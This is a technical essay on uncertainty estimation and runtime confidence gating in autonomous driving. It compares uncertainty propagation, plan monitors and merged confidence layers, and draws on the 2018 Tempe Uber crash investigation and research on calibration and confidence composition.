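# Whether autonomous driving needs a shared confidence layer that controls when a plan is carried out

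## What would a shared confidence layer do in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands through a chain of software components. Perception finds what is around the car. Prediction forecasts how those things will move. Planning chooses the car's path, and a controller converts that path into commands. Any of these components can be wrong, and many can estimate how wrong they might be. A shared confidence layer would combine those estimates into one signal and use it to decide whether to carry out the plan, replace it with a more cautious one, or stop the car and call for help.

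Whether a car needs such a layer depends on what it would add to two simpler arrangements: one in which the planner receives the confidence estimates and accounts for them itself, and one in which a separate check inspects the finished plan. People often argue for all three together as ways of making the car "aware of its uncertainty", but each needs its own justification.

### The parts of a driving system

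When a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras supply color and texture, its lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and its radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Perception combines these data and outputs an object, in this case a bicycle 30 meters ahead moving at 5 meters per second. Prediction then outputs one or more paths the bicycle might follow over the next few seconds. Planning uses those paths to choose the car's own path and speed.

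These boundaries are less distinct in an end-to-end planner, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Its appeal is that engineers can train perception and planning together. If they train perception by itself, the training signal doesn't show which errors matter for driving, and the network may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the vehicle directly ahead. That example comes from *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 position paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues. The paper favors joint training but notes that learning from the driving signal alone takes a great deal of data. It therefore recommends extra outputs at each stage, such as depth and object classes, which speed up training and give people something to inspect.

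The blurring matters for a confidence layer because a modular system has an obvious place to measure uncertainty in perception, while an end-to-end network has one only if its designers build it in. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) proposed an end-to-end control network that estimates its uncertainty through dropout. The software runs the network several times with different units randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates uncertainty at an intermediate stage of an end-to-end planner, which divides a top-down view of the road into a grid, computes a central estimate and a spread for each cell, and uses the resulting map when it samples candidate paths.

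### Kinds of doubt, and what a car can do about them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the scene, as when low sun washes out a traffic light and the pixels do not show which lamp is lit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the car encounters a kind of vehicle that was missing from its training data. McAllister and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as a measure of familiarity. More training data can reduce it, but cannot recover the detail missing from the washed-out pixels.

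Neither kind is much use to the rest of the system unless it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the perception system assigns a 99 percent probability that the lane is clear to each of a thousand stretches of road. If it is well calibrated, about ten of those stretches will turn out to be blocked. If a hundred are blocked, every later calculation that relies on the figure understates the danger tenfold.

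*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces how a falsely confident estimate can travel through a car. A camera and a lidar slip out of alignment by one degree, which shifts positions sideways by 1.75 meters at a range of 100 meters. The camera detects a cyclist or pedestrian, and the software attaches the wrong lidar points to the detection. The tracker then reports a precise position that happens to be wrong, prediction produces a narrow fan of paths from it, and the planner accepts a gap that is too small. The stated uncertainty is low at every step. A layer that merged those estimates would be merging a set of reassuring numbers, and it would let the plan through. (A check that compared the camera with the lidar directly might do better, but that is a different device.)

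When a system rejects its normal plan, it needs a fallback, which can be slowing down, stopping, or following a backup path. The standards definition in Standardland's *fallback* entry is narrower. It covers a response, by a person or by the system, to a system failure or to a departure from the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions for which the system is designed). It does not list low confidence by itself as a trigger.

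Fallback often ends in a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. How a vehicle should stop depends on the situation. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, describes a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway that pulls onto the hard shoulder, brakes gently to a stop and switches on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might instead stop where it is. A confidence layer that sends only a "stop" signal does not specify which of these to do.

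### Three designs

The designs are easier to tell apart with some notation. Perception is module 1, prediction is module 2 and planning is module 3. Module $i$ outputs a value $y_i$ and an uncertainty $s_i$, and passes both to module $i+1$. For the cyclist, $y_1$ might be a position and $s_1$ an error of plus or minus half a meter. For a class label, $s_1$ might be a list of probabilities, such as 70 percent bicycle and 30 percent pedestrian. The $s_i$ therefore rarely come in the same units, which is one reason they are hard to merge.

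**Propagation** means that each module uses the uncertainty of the module before it:

$$(y_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f_{i+1}(y_i, s_i)$$

If the predicted chance that the cyclist will swerve around a parked car is 20 percent, the planner can leave more room or stay back. The planner still makes the final decision. *SUPER-AD* is an example of this design, since its uncertainty map influences the choice of path and no separate component can veto the result.

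**A monitor on the final plan** takes $y_3$ and whatever evidence $x$ its designers give it, and returns a verdict $m(y_3, x)$, either pass or reject. It does not need to receive any of the $s_i$. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) describes a recent example. The system uses a language model to judge the intent behind an interaction between vehicles, scores how far that intent diverges from the geometry of the scene, and can hold back a planned maneuver before the car commits to it. In replays of one case in which a car drifted off the road, the monitor fired 161 milliseconds before the car would have left its corridor, and it kept the car inside in all ten runs. The first version also produced nine false triggers in 5.9 minutes. Xu and Sankar traced all nine to a scoring rule that counted uncertainty as half a conflict. After they changed the rule to count an uncertain judgment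 as no judgment, the rate fell to about one false trigger every three minutes.

**A cross-component confidence layer** merges the uncertainties of all the modules and gates the plan on the result:

$$u = g(s_1, s_2, s_3), \qquad \text{execute } y_3 \text{ if } u \le \tau, \text{ otherwise use the fallback}$$

Here $g$ is the merging rule and $\tau$ is the threshold; later sections cover how to choose them. This design is distinctive because it can respond to a combination of small problems, none of which would raise an alarm alone. For example, the detection of an object and the prediction of its path might both be slightly uncertain, and the planner's margin slightly thin. Combining these signals is also the design's main weakness, because $u$ can rise for reasons unrelated to where the car is going.

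A team can adopt one of these designs without the others. For example, it could build a planner that makes excellent use of $s_2$ without adding an override, or add a monitor to a planner that ignores uncertainty. The case for the confidence layer depends on what problems it catches that the other two designs miss.

### What the early papers asked for

McAllister and colleagues started from the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error passed straight into motion planning. They argued that improving each part is necessary but not enough, because small errors accumulate along the chain. They wanted every module to accept the uncertainty of its inputs and pass on the uncertainty of its outputs, and engineers to combine these uncertainties in a principled way into a measure for the whole system.

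McAllister and colleagues describe an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path. The perception system detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception outputs only a hard label, the prediction system leaves out the turn, whereas probabilities would keep it as a possibility that the planner can leave room for. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper reports no driving test. McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on prediction modules that take uncertain inputs, and they warned that the usual approximations can understate the uncertainty. They also doubted that estimates from some popular methods, such as running several networks side by side, would combine into anything meaningful.

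Most of the paper therefore concerns how uncertainty propagates. The idea of a confidence layer starts with the sentence about whole-system uncertainty, but McAllister and colleagues did not propose a threshold for that uncertainty or a component that could block a plan. They left the response to a decision module that weighs consequences and has subtler options than stopping, such as moving the car to get a better view. They also observed that a car that only minimized collision risk would never move, so any gate has to accept some risk.

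Two years later Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a fuller architecture and a much more definite rule. Perception reports uncertainty about what objects are and where they are. An intention-recognition module turns this into a distribution over the paths that other road users might take. The planner then looks for the best course of action under what mathematicians call a chance constraint:

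$$\text{maximize expected reward subject to } \Pr(\text{failure}) \le \delta$$

In a self-driving car, failure mainly means a collision, and a regulator or operator would set the risk limit $\delta$. To estimate the risk, the system projects a tube of probable positions for each vehicle and measures where two tubes overlap at the same moment. The planner searches a branching tree of actions and observations and cuts off any branch whose risk exceeds $\delta$. If no safe plan remains, a higher-level planner changes the short-term goal, for instance by giving up on overtaking.

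Khonji and colleagues did want plans rejected because of uncertainty, but by the planner itself. Their limit, $\delta$, caps the probability of a particular harm, whereas $u$ measures doubt. A car can be very unsure what a distant object is while running almost no risk of hitting it. Like the 2017 paper, theirs is a proposal with a research agenda, and neither describes a separate layer that overrules the planner.

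### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator was behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes them in unusual detail.

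| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
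| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the handover from perception to prediction failed. Whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Without a history, an object had no known motion, so the system usually predicted that it would stay where it was. When a label lasted for two readings in a row, the software assumed the typical goal for that class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that meant continuing along the lane. The woman was walking steadily toward the car's path the whole time, but the software didn't predict that she would enter it until 1.5 seconds before impact.

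The system never labeled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes infer such a path from a person's speed if it had continuously labeled that person a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber called this pause action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 meters per second squared, or a change in deceleration (jerk) above 5 meters per second cubed. Uber had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Afterward, the system would brake as hard as it could only if that could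 still prevent the crash. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car was traveling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, an instant before impact.

Rough arithmetic on the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her without the pause. With 1.2 seconds to go, it was about 22 meters from her. Stopping from 43 mph at a steady 7 meters per second squared takes about 27 meters, and under Uber's jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. Without any pause, braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s. To stop short of her within the same limits, the car had to begin braking at least about 2.2 seconds before impact. A confidence signal could therefore have stopped the car in time only if it came in the upper part of the table, while the labels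 were still changing.

### What each design could have changed

Propagating uncertainty might have fixed the broken handover. If perception had passed on probabilities for several labels instead of a single label, the label would not have switched and triggered the reset. The accumulated positions would then plausibly have shown something moving sideways toward the car's lane. However, probabilities over a list of behaviors help little when the list omits the true one, and this list did not include midblock crossing. McAllister and colleagues had identified detecting such misspecified models as an open problem the year before.

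Whether a monitor on the final plan would have helped depends on where it got its evidence. One that relied on the same predicted paths would have approved the plan until about 1.5 seconds before impact, because no path conflicted with it before then. The car already had an independent monitor, Volvo's factory emergency braking, a local check that could detect pedestrians without access to the other modules' confidence. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and partly because the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The car did not have to stop to avoid her, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed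 ideal sensors, which makes the result optimistic, but a closed-course test by the British group Thatcham Research supports it. In that test, a standard XC90 either missed a crash dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

The crash also provides a good argument for the cross-component layer. The object's label kept changing, its velocity estimate kept disappearing and its predicted path jumped between two answers, which together strongly suggest that the system did not understand the object. A gate that acted on these changes 3.8 seconds before impact would have had time to stop the car gently. But a layer built only on each module's current estimate could have missed them, because a classifier can be confident in "vehicle" at one moment and equally confident in "other" the next, which keeps every $s_i$ low and therefore $u$ low too. The NTSB's timeline gives labels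 and paths but no confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether this happened. False alarms are another difficulty. Uber had already weakened its emergency braking because it feared them, and a gate that slowed the car every time a label changed would probably have triggered far more often.

Uber's repairs were narrower. The company made the software keep an object's history when the label changed, added midblock crossing to the goals it could assign to a pedestrian, removed the pause, raised the jerk limit to 20, and left Volvo's braking switched on. In a simulated replay of the crash, Uber's September 2018 software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is some evidence that ordinary bug-fixing could have prevented the crash without a confidence layer, although Uber ran the test itself, on a scene it already knew, and tested several changes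 at once.

Some of the failures were beyond what any of the three designs could fix. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Jaywalking was also a known hazard that Uber didn't need better uncertainty estimates to discover. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Operators trained for jaywalkers with motorized dummies, but the software they supervised did not include jaywalking among the behaviors it could predict.

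## How can separate uncertainty estimates be combined into one signal?

A confidence layer must combine the outputs of several components into one figure before it can compare that figure with a threshold. This is difficult because the components measure uncertainty in different units and tend to fail at the same time. Even a reasonable-looking formula can therefore give a figure that matches no real frequency.

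### Where the numbers come from

The easiest uncertainty estimate to obtain is one that a classifier already produces. The network gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. The rescaled scores look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't ensure that they are well calibrated. The scores also add up to one even when the object belongs to none of the classes.

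Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. Dropout imitates an ensemble by running a single network repeatedly. Both are slow. In experiments on text-processing software in *PASC*, Kotte (2026) needed 20 runs per input for a dropout estimate. Evidential methods need only one run because they train the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Uncertainty is high when no class has much evidence.

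Conformal prediction is a correction that engineers apply to a finished model. They set aside some labeled examples, score how badly each true answer fits the model's output, and find the cutoff that 90 percent of those scores fall below. For a new input, the software keeps every answer that scores below the cutoff. This set contains the true answer at least 90 percent of the time on average, if new inputs resemble the ones set aside. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, so "bicycle or pedestrian" is a less certain result than "bicycle" alone. *UNCAP* (2025), a planning system for cars that share what they see, uses the method to give each detected object an uncertainty score.

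Two networks that use the same method can still produce uncertainty scores on different scales. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) applied one evidential method to three networks that label each pixel of a street scene as path, object or background. DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer labeled 97, 97 and 96 percent of pixels correctly. Their average uncertainty on those correct pixels was 0.34, 1.07 and 0.42, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 1.10 for three classes. Mask2Former's average was close to the maximum even though it was slightly the most accurate of the three. DINOv2 averaged only 0.85 on the pixels it got wrong, so a shared cutoff of 1.0 would reject a typical correct pixel from Mask2Former and accept a typical mistake from DINOv2.

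The raw $s_i$ therefore need converting before they are merged, and the natural common unit is a calibrated probability that the component's output is right. *SUPER-AD* does part of this conversion. Its network attaches a spread to each raw class score, but the same spread can mean different levels of confidence depending on the score it surrounds. The software therefore draws many random scores from that spread, converts each draw to probabilities and averages the probabilities. Each component also needs its own definition of "right". For a position estimate, it might mean "within half a meter", and a different tolerance gives a different probability.

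### Four merging rules

Let $c_i$ be the calibrated probability that component $i$ is right, and let $C$ be the merged confidence, so that $u = 1 - C$. The simplest rules set $C$ to the product $c_1c_2c_3$, the minimum of the three, or a weighted average of them.

| Confidence of the three components | Product | Minimum | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
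| 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The product of the components' confidence scores falls when several components are slightly uncertain, which is the situation a cross-component layer is supposed to catch. The minimum misses this situation because it depends only on the lowest score. Comparing the minimum with a threshold is the same as giving each component its own alarm and stopping when any one goes off, so a layer that uses this rule adds only a shared connection between local alarms. The average has the opposite defect, because two confident components can mask a third that is very uncertain.

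*SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a system for sharing control between a person and an automated driver, takes a weighted average of two variances, one measuring how much the planner's candidate paths differ within a frame and the other how much they change between frames. It requests human input when the average is high. Both variances come from the planner, so they share a unit and the average is well defined, but it doesn't combine uncertainty from different components.

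The fourth option is to learn the rule from data. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a small network to predict collisions within the next three seconds from messages in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The network's inputs are the detected obstacles, predicted paths, planned path and control commands over five consecutive frames. It is a working example of one signal built from every component, although its inputs do not include uncertainty scores.

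Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator on highway cut-ins and an intersection without protected turns. With a threshold chosen to flag 5 percent of safe frames, it caught 49 percent of the dangerous frames on the highway and 65 percent at the intersection. Its median warning came 4.2 seconds before a collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection. The best of three other monitors, one of which was a time-to-collision rule, caught 11 percent of the dangerous frames on the highway and 35 percent at the intersection.

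The false alarms are harder to accept. On the highway, the monitor caught all 25 collisions, but its reported precision implies that it also raised at least one alarm in about 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely.

Cheng and colleagues also retrained the network on fewer inputs, which helps show whether merging is useful. They measured the results with F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. At the intersection, perception messages alone scored 62.0, against 67.8 for all four kinds of message. On the highway the scores were 28.3 and 30.1, a gap that could easily be chance. Adding only prediction to perception lowered the intersection score to 60.8. Most of what this monitor could detect was detectable from perception messages alone, though the other components' messages together improved detection somewhat at the intersection.

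### When the errors are related

Suppose that perception, prediction and planning are each right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right $0.95^3$, or 85.7 percent, of the time. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the most that anyone can say comes from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which for $n$ components with reliabilities $p_i$ are

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\right) \le \Pr(\text{all right}) \le \min_i p_i$$

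If three components are each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are not assumed to be independent, all three are right at once between 85 and 95 percent of the time. The figure is 85 percent when their errors never coincide, because the three 5 percent error rates add up to 15 percent, and 95 percent when all three always fail together. For components that are each right 80 percent of the time, the range is 40 to 80 percent, and independence gives 51.2 percent.

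For reliable components, assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case, so the assumption does little harm. For weak ones, the bounds quickly become useless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with chains of AI agents, not cars, points out that for four components that are each 75 percent reliable, the guaranteed minimum for their combined reliability is zero.

In a car, the errors are almost certainly related. Low sun can spoil the camera image for the pedestrian detector, the lane finder and the traffic-light reader at once. A wrong position from perception also tends to produce a wrong path from prediction. Shared training data has a similar effect, because if engineers train perception and prediction on the same recorded drives, and no horse-drawn carriage appears in them, both components will be unreliable when one turns up.

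When every component must be right, multiplying their probabilities as if their errors were independent gives too pessimistic a result if the errors overlap, and the car slows or stops more than it needs to. When one working component is enough, as with two redundant sensors, the same assumption underestimates the risk. Two sensors that each fail 5 percent of the time will fail together 0.25 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 5 percent of the time if fog blinds both.

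In Kotte's text experiments, software found names in a sentence, matched them to an encyclopedia and sorted them by type. With each of the three stages calibrated separately to 90 percent, all three would succeed together about 73 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Kotte measured 86.5 percent, which shows that the errors overlapped. But nearly all the failures fell in the hardest fifth of the sentences, where joint success was only 30 percent. A driving system with the same pattern would look acceptable on average but be wrong most of the time in difficult scenes.

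One remedy is to set a stricter error limit for each stage. Splitting the permitted 10 percent error equally among the three stages raised joint success to 93.4 percent. Kotte instead calibrated only the worst stage score for each sentence, a version of the minimum rule, and joint success was 96.4 percent overall and 82 percent in the hardest fifth. The minimum can therefore support a joint guarantee even though it cannot add up small uncertainties across stages. However, the guarantee holds only on average, and the hardest sentences fell short of 90 percent under every method.

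Engineers can also measure how the errors are related. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) does this with copulas, functions that describe how variables move together without changing how each behaves separately, and uses the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds where the relation is unknown. In one test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the guaranteed minimum rose from 0.25 with pairwise data alone to 0.41 with richer measurements of how the components behaved together. The team needs data from the components running together, and has to collect it again when one of them changes.

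### Confidence composition

None of these rules specifies what the combined figure is a probability of. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes starting from a mathematical proof of safety. Such a proof guarantees safety as long as its assumptions hold, for instance that the vehicle responds to its controls as the model predicts. The useful probability is therefore the chance that the assumptions hold at this moment, which is a lower bound on the chance that the vehicle is safe.

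The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. It lists six assumptions, including that the error in the distance to an obstacle is limited, that no obstacles are missed and that there are no false detections. Always requiring all six would make confidence in the vehicle needlessly low. The assumption about missed obstacles matters only when the vehicle has detected none, while those about distance error and false detections matter only when it has detected one. A logical formula records which assumptions count in which situation. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two kinds of detection error, but the reasoning in the text is clear.) The paper also rejects simply multiplying the separate estimates, because a blurry sonar image can undermine several assumptions about the same detector at once.

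Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022), turned the proposal into a method with three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. The assumptions should also be relevant, meaning that the vehicle usually gets into trouble when they fail. Otherwise the alarm would go off in harmless situations.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded runs with known outcomes. A weight in the calibration can penalize overconfidence more heavily than excess caution.
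3. Merge the monitors with a composition function suited to the logical formula.

Five functions were tried for combining the monitors' estimates when two assumptions must both hold. Logistic regression and a Bayesian update need data from the monitors running together, while the product, the squared product and a weighted average don't.

They then proved limits on how wrong the merged figure can be. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the monitors' outputs, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their largest calibration errors. For the product, the average gap between the stated confidence and the true frequency with which both assumptions hold is at most

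$$\max\left[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1e_2\right]$$

If both errors are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, the merged figure can be off by about 14 percentage points on average. Extending this limit from the assumptions to actual safety adds two more terms, which cover cases where the vehicle stays safe even though its model or its assumptions have failed. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is never below 0.5, which is too large to be useful.

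They also proved a lower bound, because overconfidence matters more than average error in a safety device. When the product of the two monitors' confidences is $x$, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least $(x-e_1)(x-e_2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the monitors' calibration errors and $x$ exceeds both. With errors of 0.05, a stated confidence of 90 percent guarantees a probability of only 72 percent. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a stated 50 percent guarantees only 25 percent. The true probability may be much higher. The proofs cover only two monitors and require the two assumptions to be independent once the merged confidence is known.

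The first case study was the mountain car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The second was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipe, with a one-in-three chance that a steering fin would jam. In both, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and the other checked whether its motion fitted the model. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a random safe moment gets a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

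| Signal used to predict safety | Mountain car: ranking score | Mountain car: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: ranking score | Underwater vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
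| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Merging the estimates clearly helped on the mountain car. On the underwater vehicle, their product was barely better than the state monitor alone, and only the Bayesian update ranked moments much better than the monitor did. But the Bayesian update had the worst calibration of any signal on the mountain car, so no merging function was best in every case.

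Penalizing overconfidence also gave mixed results. On the underwater vehicle it removed the product's overconfidence but nearly tripled its calibration error, from 0.11 to 0.31. On the mountain car it barely changed the product's overconfidence, because the motion monitor became more cautious overall but less so at the top of its range. Ruchkin and colleagues took this as a reason to use the merged confidence as an early warning and not as the final judgment on safety, but a gate that blocks plans would use it much more like a final judgment.

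A road car would need many more than two monitors. It would also need a safety proof that covers other drivers as well as the whole loop of sensing, planning and motion. The 2022 study used a known hill in one case and a simplified model of one vehicle in the other.

Later work has filled some gaps around the method but has not applied it to a full driving system. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically still report only whether the system has broken a constraint, and usually lack a way to pass their evidence up through a modular safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does pass evidence up, by counting good and bad frames from a traffic cone detector over a ten-frame window and converting the counts into belief, disbelief and an uncommitted remainder. Under the usual conversion, eight good frames and two bad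 ones give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and a remainder of 0.17, while a single good frame gives 0.33, 0 and 0.67. This distinguishes having little evidence from having evidence of poor performance, which a single probability can't do. However, the monitor has to count the cones that the detector missed, which is possible in a simulator, where every cone's position is known, but not on a road.

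### What a single number leaves out

Suppose $u$ rises to 0.4 as the car approaches a junction. The car should brake if the cause is a half-hidden person at the crosswalk ahead, but it doesn't need to respond if the cause is a shape behind a fence that could be a dog or a trash can. The gate receives the same value in both cases. The value also doesn't show how soon the car must respond. Doubt about an object 100 meters away may clear up as the car gets closer, while the same doubt at 15 meters needs an immediate response.

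Merging the estimates can also make it harder to choose a fallback, because, as Ruchkin and colleagues noted in 2021, a system must identify the cause of low confidence before it can react properly. They suggested tracing the low confidence back through the layers of monitors, which works only if the software keeps the separate values after merging them. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) presents a method that keeps them. It builds its error margin from a separate part for each stage, so engineers can see which stage contributed most.

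A structured signal preserves more information than a single number. UNCAP uses a list with a score for each object, while *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) separates uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is. The signal can also be a map. *MapDiffusion* (2025) generates many plausible road maps for the same scene and treats their disagreement at each point as the uncertainty there. *UncAD* (2025) draws an ellipse of possible positions around each point on the road's edge and gives a score of zero to paths that are too likely to touch one.

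SUPER-AD's map shows how such a signal can still produce one number at the end. For each cell of the grid, the software adds up the probabilities of all the drivable classes to get $p$. It then computes an ambiguity $H$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when $p$ is one half, and gives the cell the score

$$S = p(1-H) + 0.5H$$

A cell that is 90 percent likely to be drivable scores about 0.71, and one at 60 percent scores about 0.50. Each candidate path gets the lowest score of any cell it crosses. This is the minimum rule again, but the software applies it after generating the candidate paths, so a doubtful patch on the far side of the road doesn't lower the score of a path that avoids it.

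In a test on difficult recorded scenes, SUPER-AD's planner scored 66.6 out of 100 with a map that ignored uncertainty and 69.2 with a map that included it. Attaching uncertainty to the road edges instead, roughly as UncAD does, scored 59.0, slightly below the 59.7 the planner scored with neither the map nor the road-edge uncertainty. The form of the signal evidently matters, but the test did not compare these structured signals with a single score for the whole scene. The map also covers only aleatoric uncertainty. It will mark pavement half hidden by a truck as uncertain, but if the network classifies an unfamiliar obstacle as road with high confidence, the map will mark the obstacle as safe to drive on.

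## Does a planner drive better when it receives uncertainty estimates?

Uncertainty propagation leaves the final decision to the planner. If good estimates already lead the planner to leave room for a half-hidden cyclist, a confidence layer has fewer unsafe plans to stop.

A closed-loop test is the natural way to find out whether uncertainty estimates improve driving, because the plans move the car in a simulator and its errors build up. An open-loop test scores each plan against a recorded drive and then puts the car back where the human driver was, so one bad plan never leads to a worse situation. Most of the evidence on passing uncertainty to the planner comes from open-loop tests or from tests that fall between the two types.

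### One planner with two predictors

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop comparison in which the same planner was connected to two prediction systems of nearly the same design, Trajectron++ and HAICU. Trajectron++ forecasts each object's path from its recent motion, and HAICU also uses the class probabilities from perception. Both output several possible futures for each vehicle, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over its position at each moment.

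The planner turns each distribution into an area that the car must avoid. Let $\mu$ be the predicted center of the other vehicle and $\Sigma$ its covariance, a matrix that records how far the position may spread in each direction. The planner draws the ellipse

$$E = \{\,y : (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta\,\}$$

and sets $\beta$ so that the ellipse contains the true center with a chosen probability $p$. For 95 percent, $\beta$ is 5.99. Cars have length and width, so two of them can touch while their centers are still meters apart. The planner therefore widens the ellipse by a rectangle $R$, which covers every offset between the centers at which the two bodies overlap. The result, written $E \oplus R$, is the keep-out region, and the car's own center has to stay outside it.

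If the other car's position has a standard deviation of 1 meter lengthwise, the ellipse reaches 2.4 meters ahead of the predicted center. Adding half the length of each 5-meter car puts the edge of the region at 7.4 meters. Doubling the standard deviation moves that edge to 9.9 meters. A less certain forecast therefore leaves the car less road to use, without the system needing an alarm or override.

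Shah and colleagues trained both predictors on a dataset that includes class probabilities. They tested the predictors on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded drives, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The planning horizon was either 3 or 8 seconds. For comparison, they added a crude third predictor that projected every vehicle forward at its current velocity and attached the same small uncertainty to every forecast.

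| Result on nuPlan | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score, 3 seconds | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Closed-loop score, 8 seconds | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress relative to the human driver, 8 seconds | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-five position error, 8 seconds (meters) | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.87 |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 seconds | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
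| Expected calibration error, 3 seconds | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Expected calibration error, 8 seconds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

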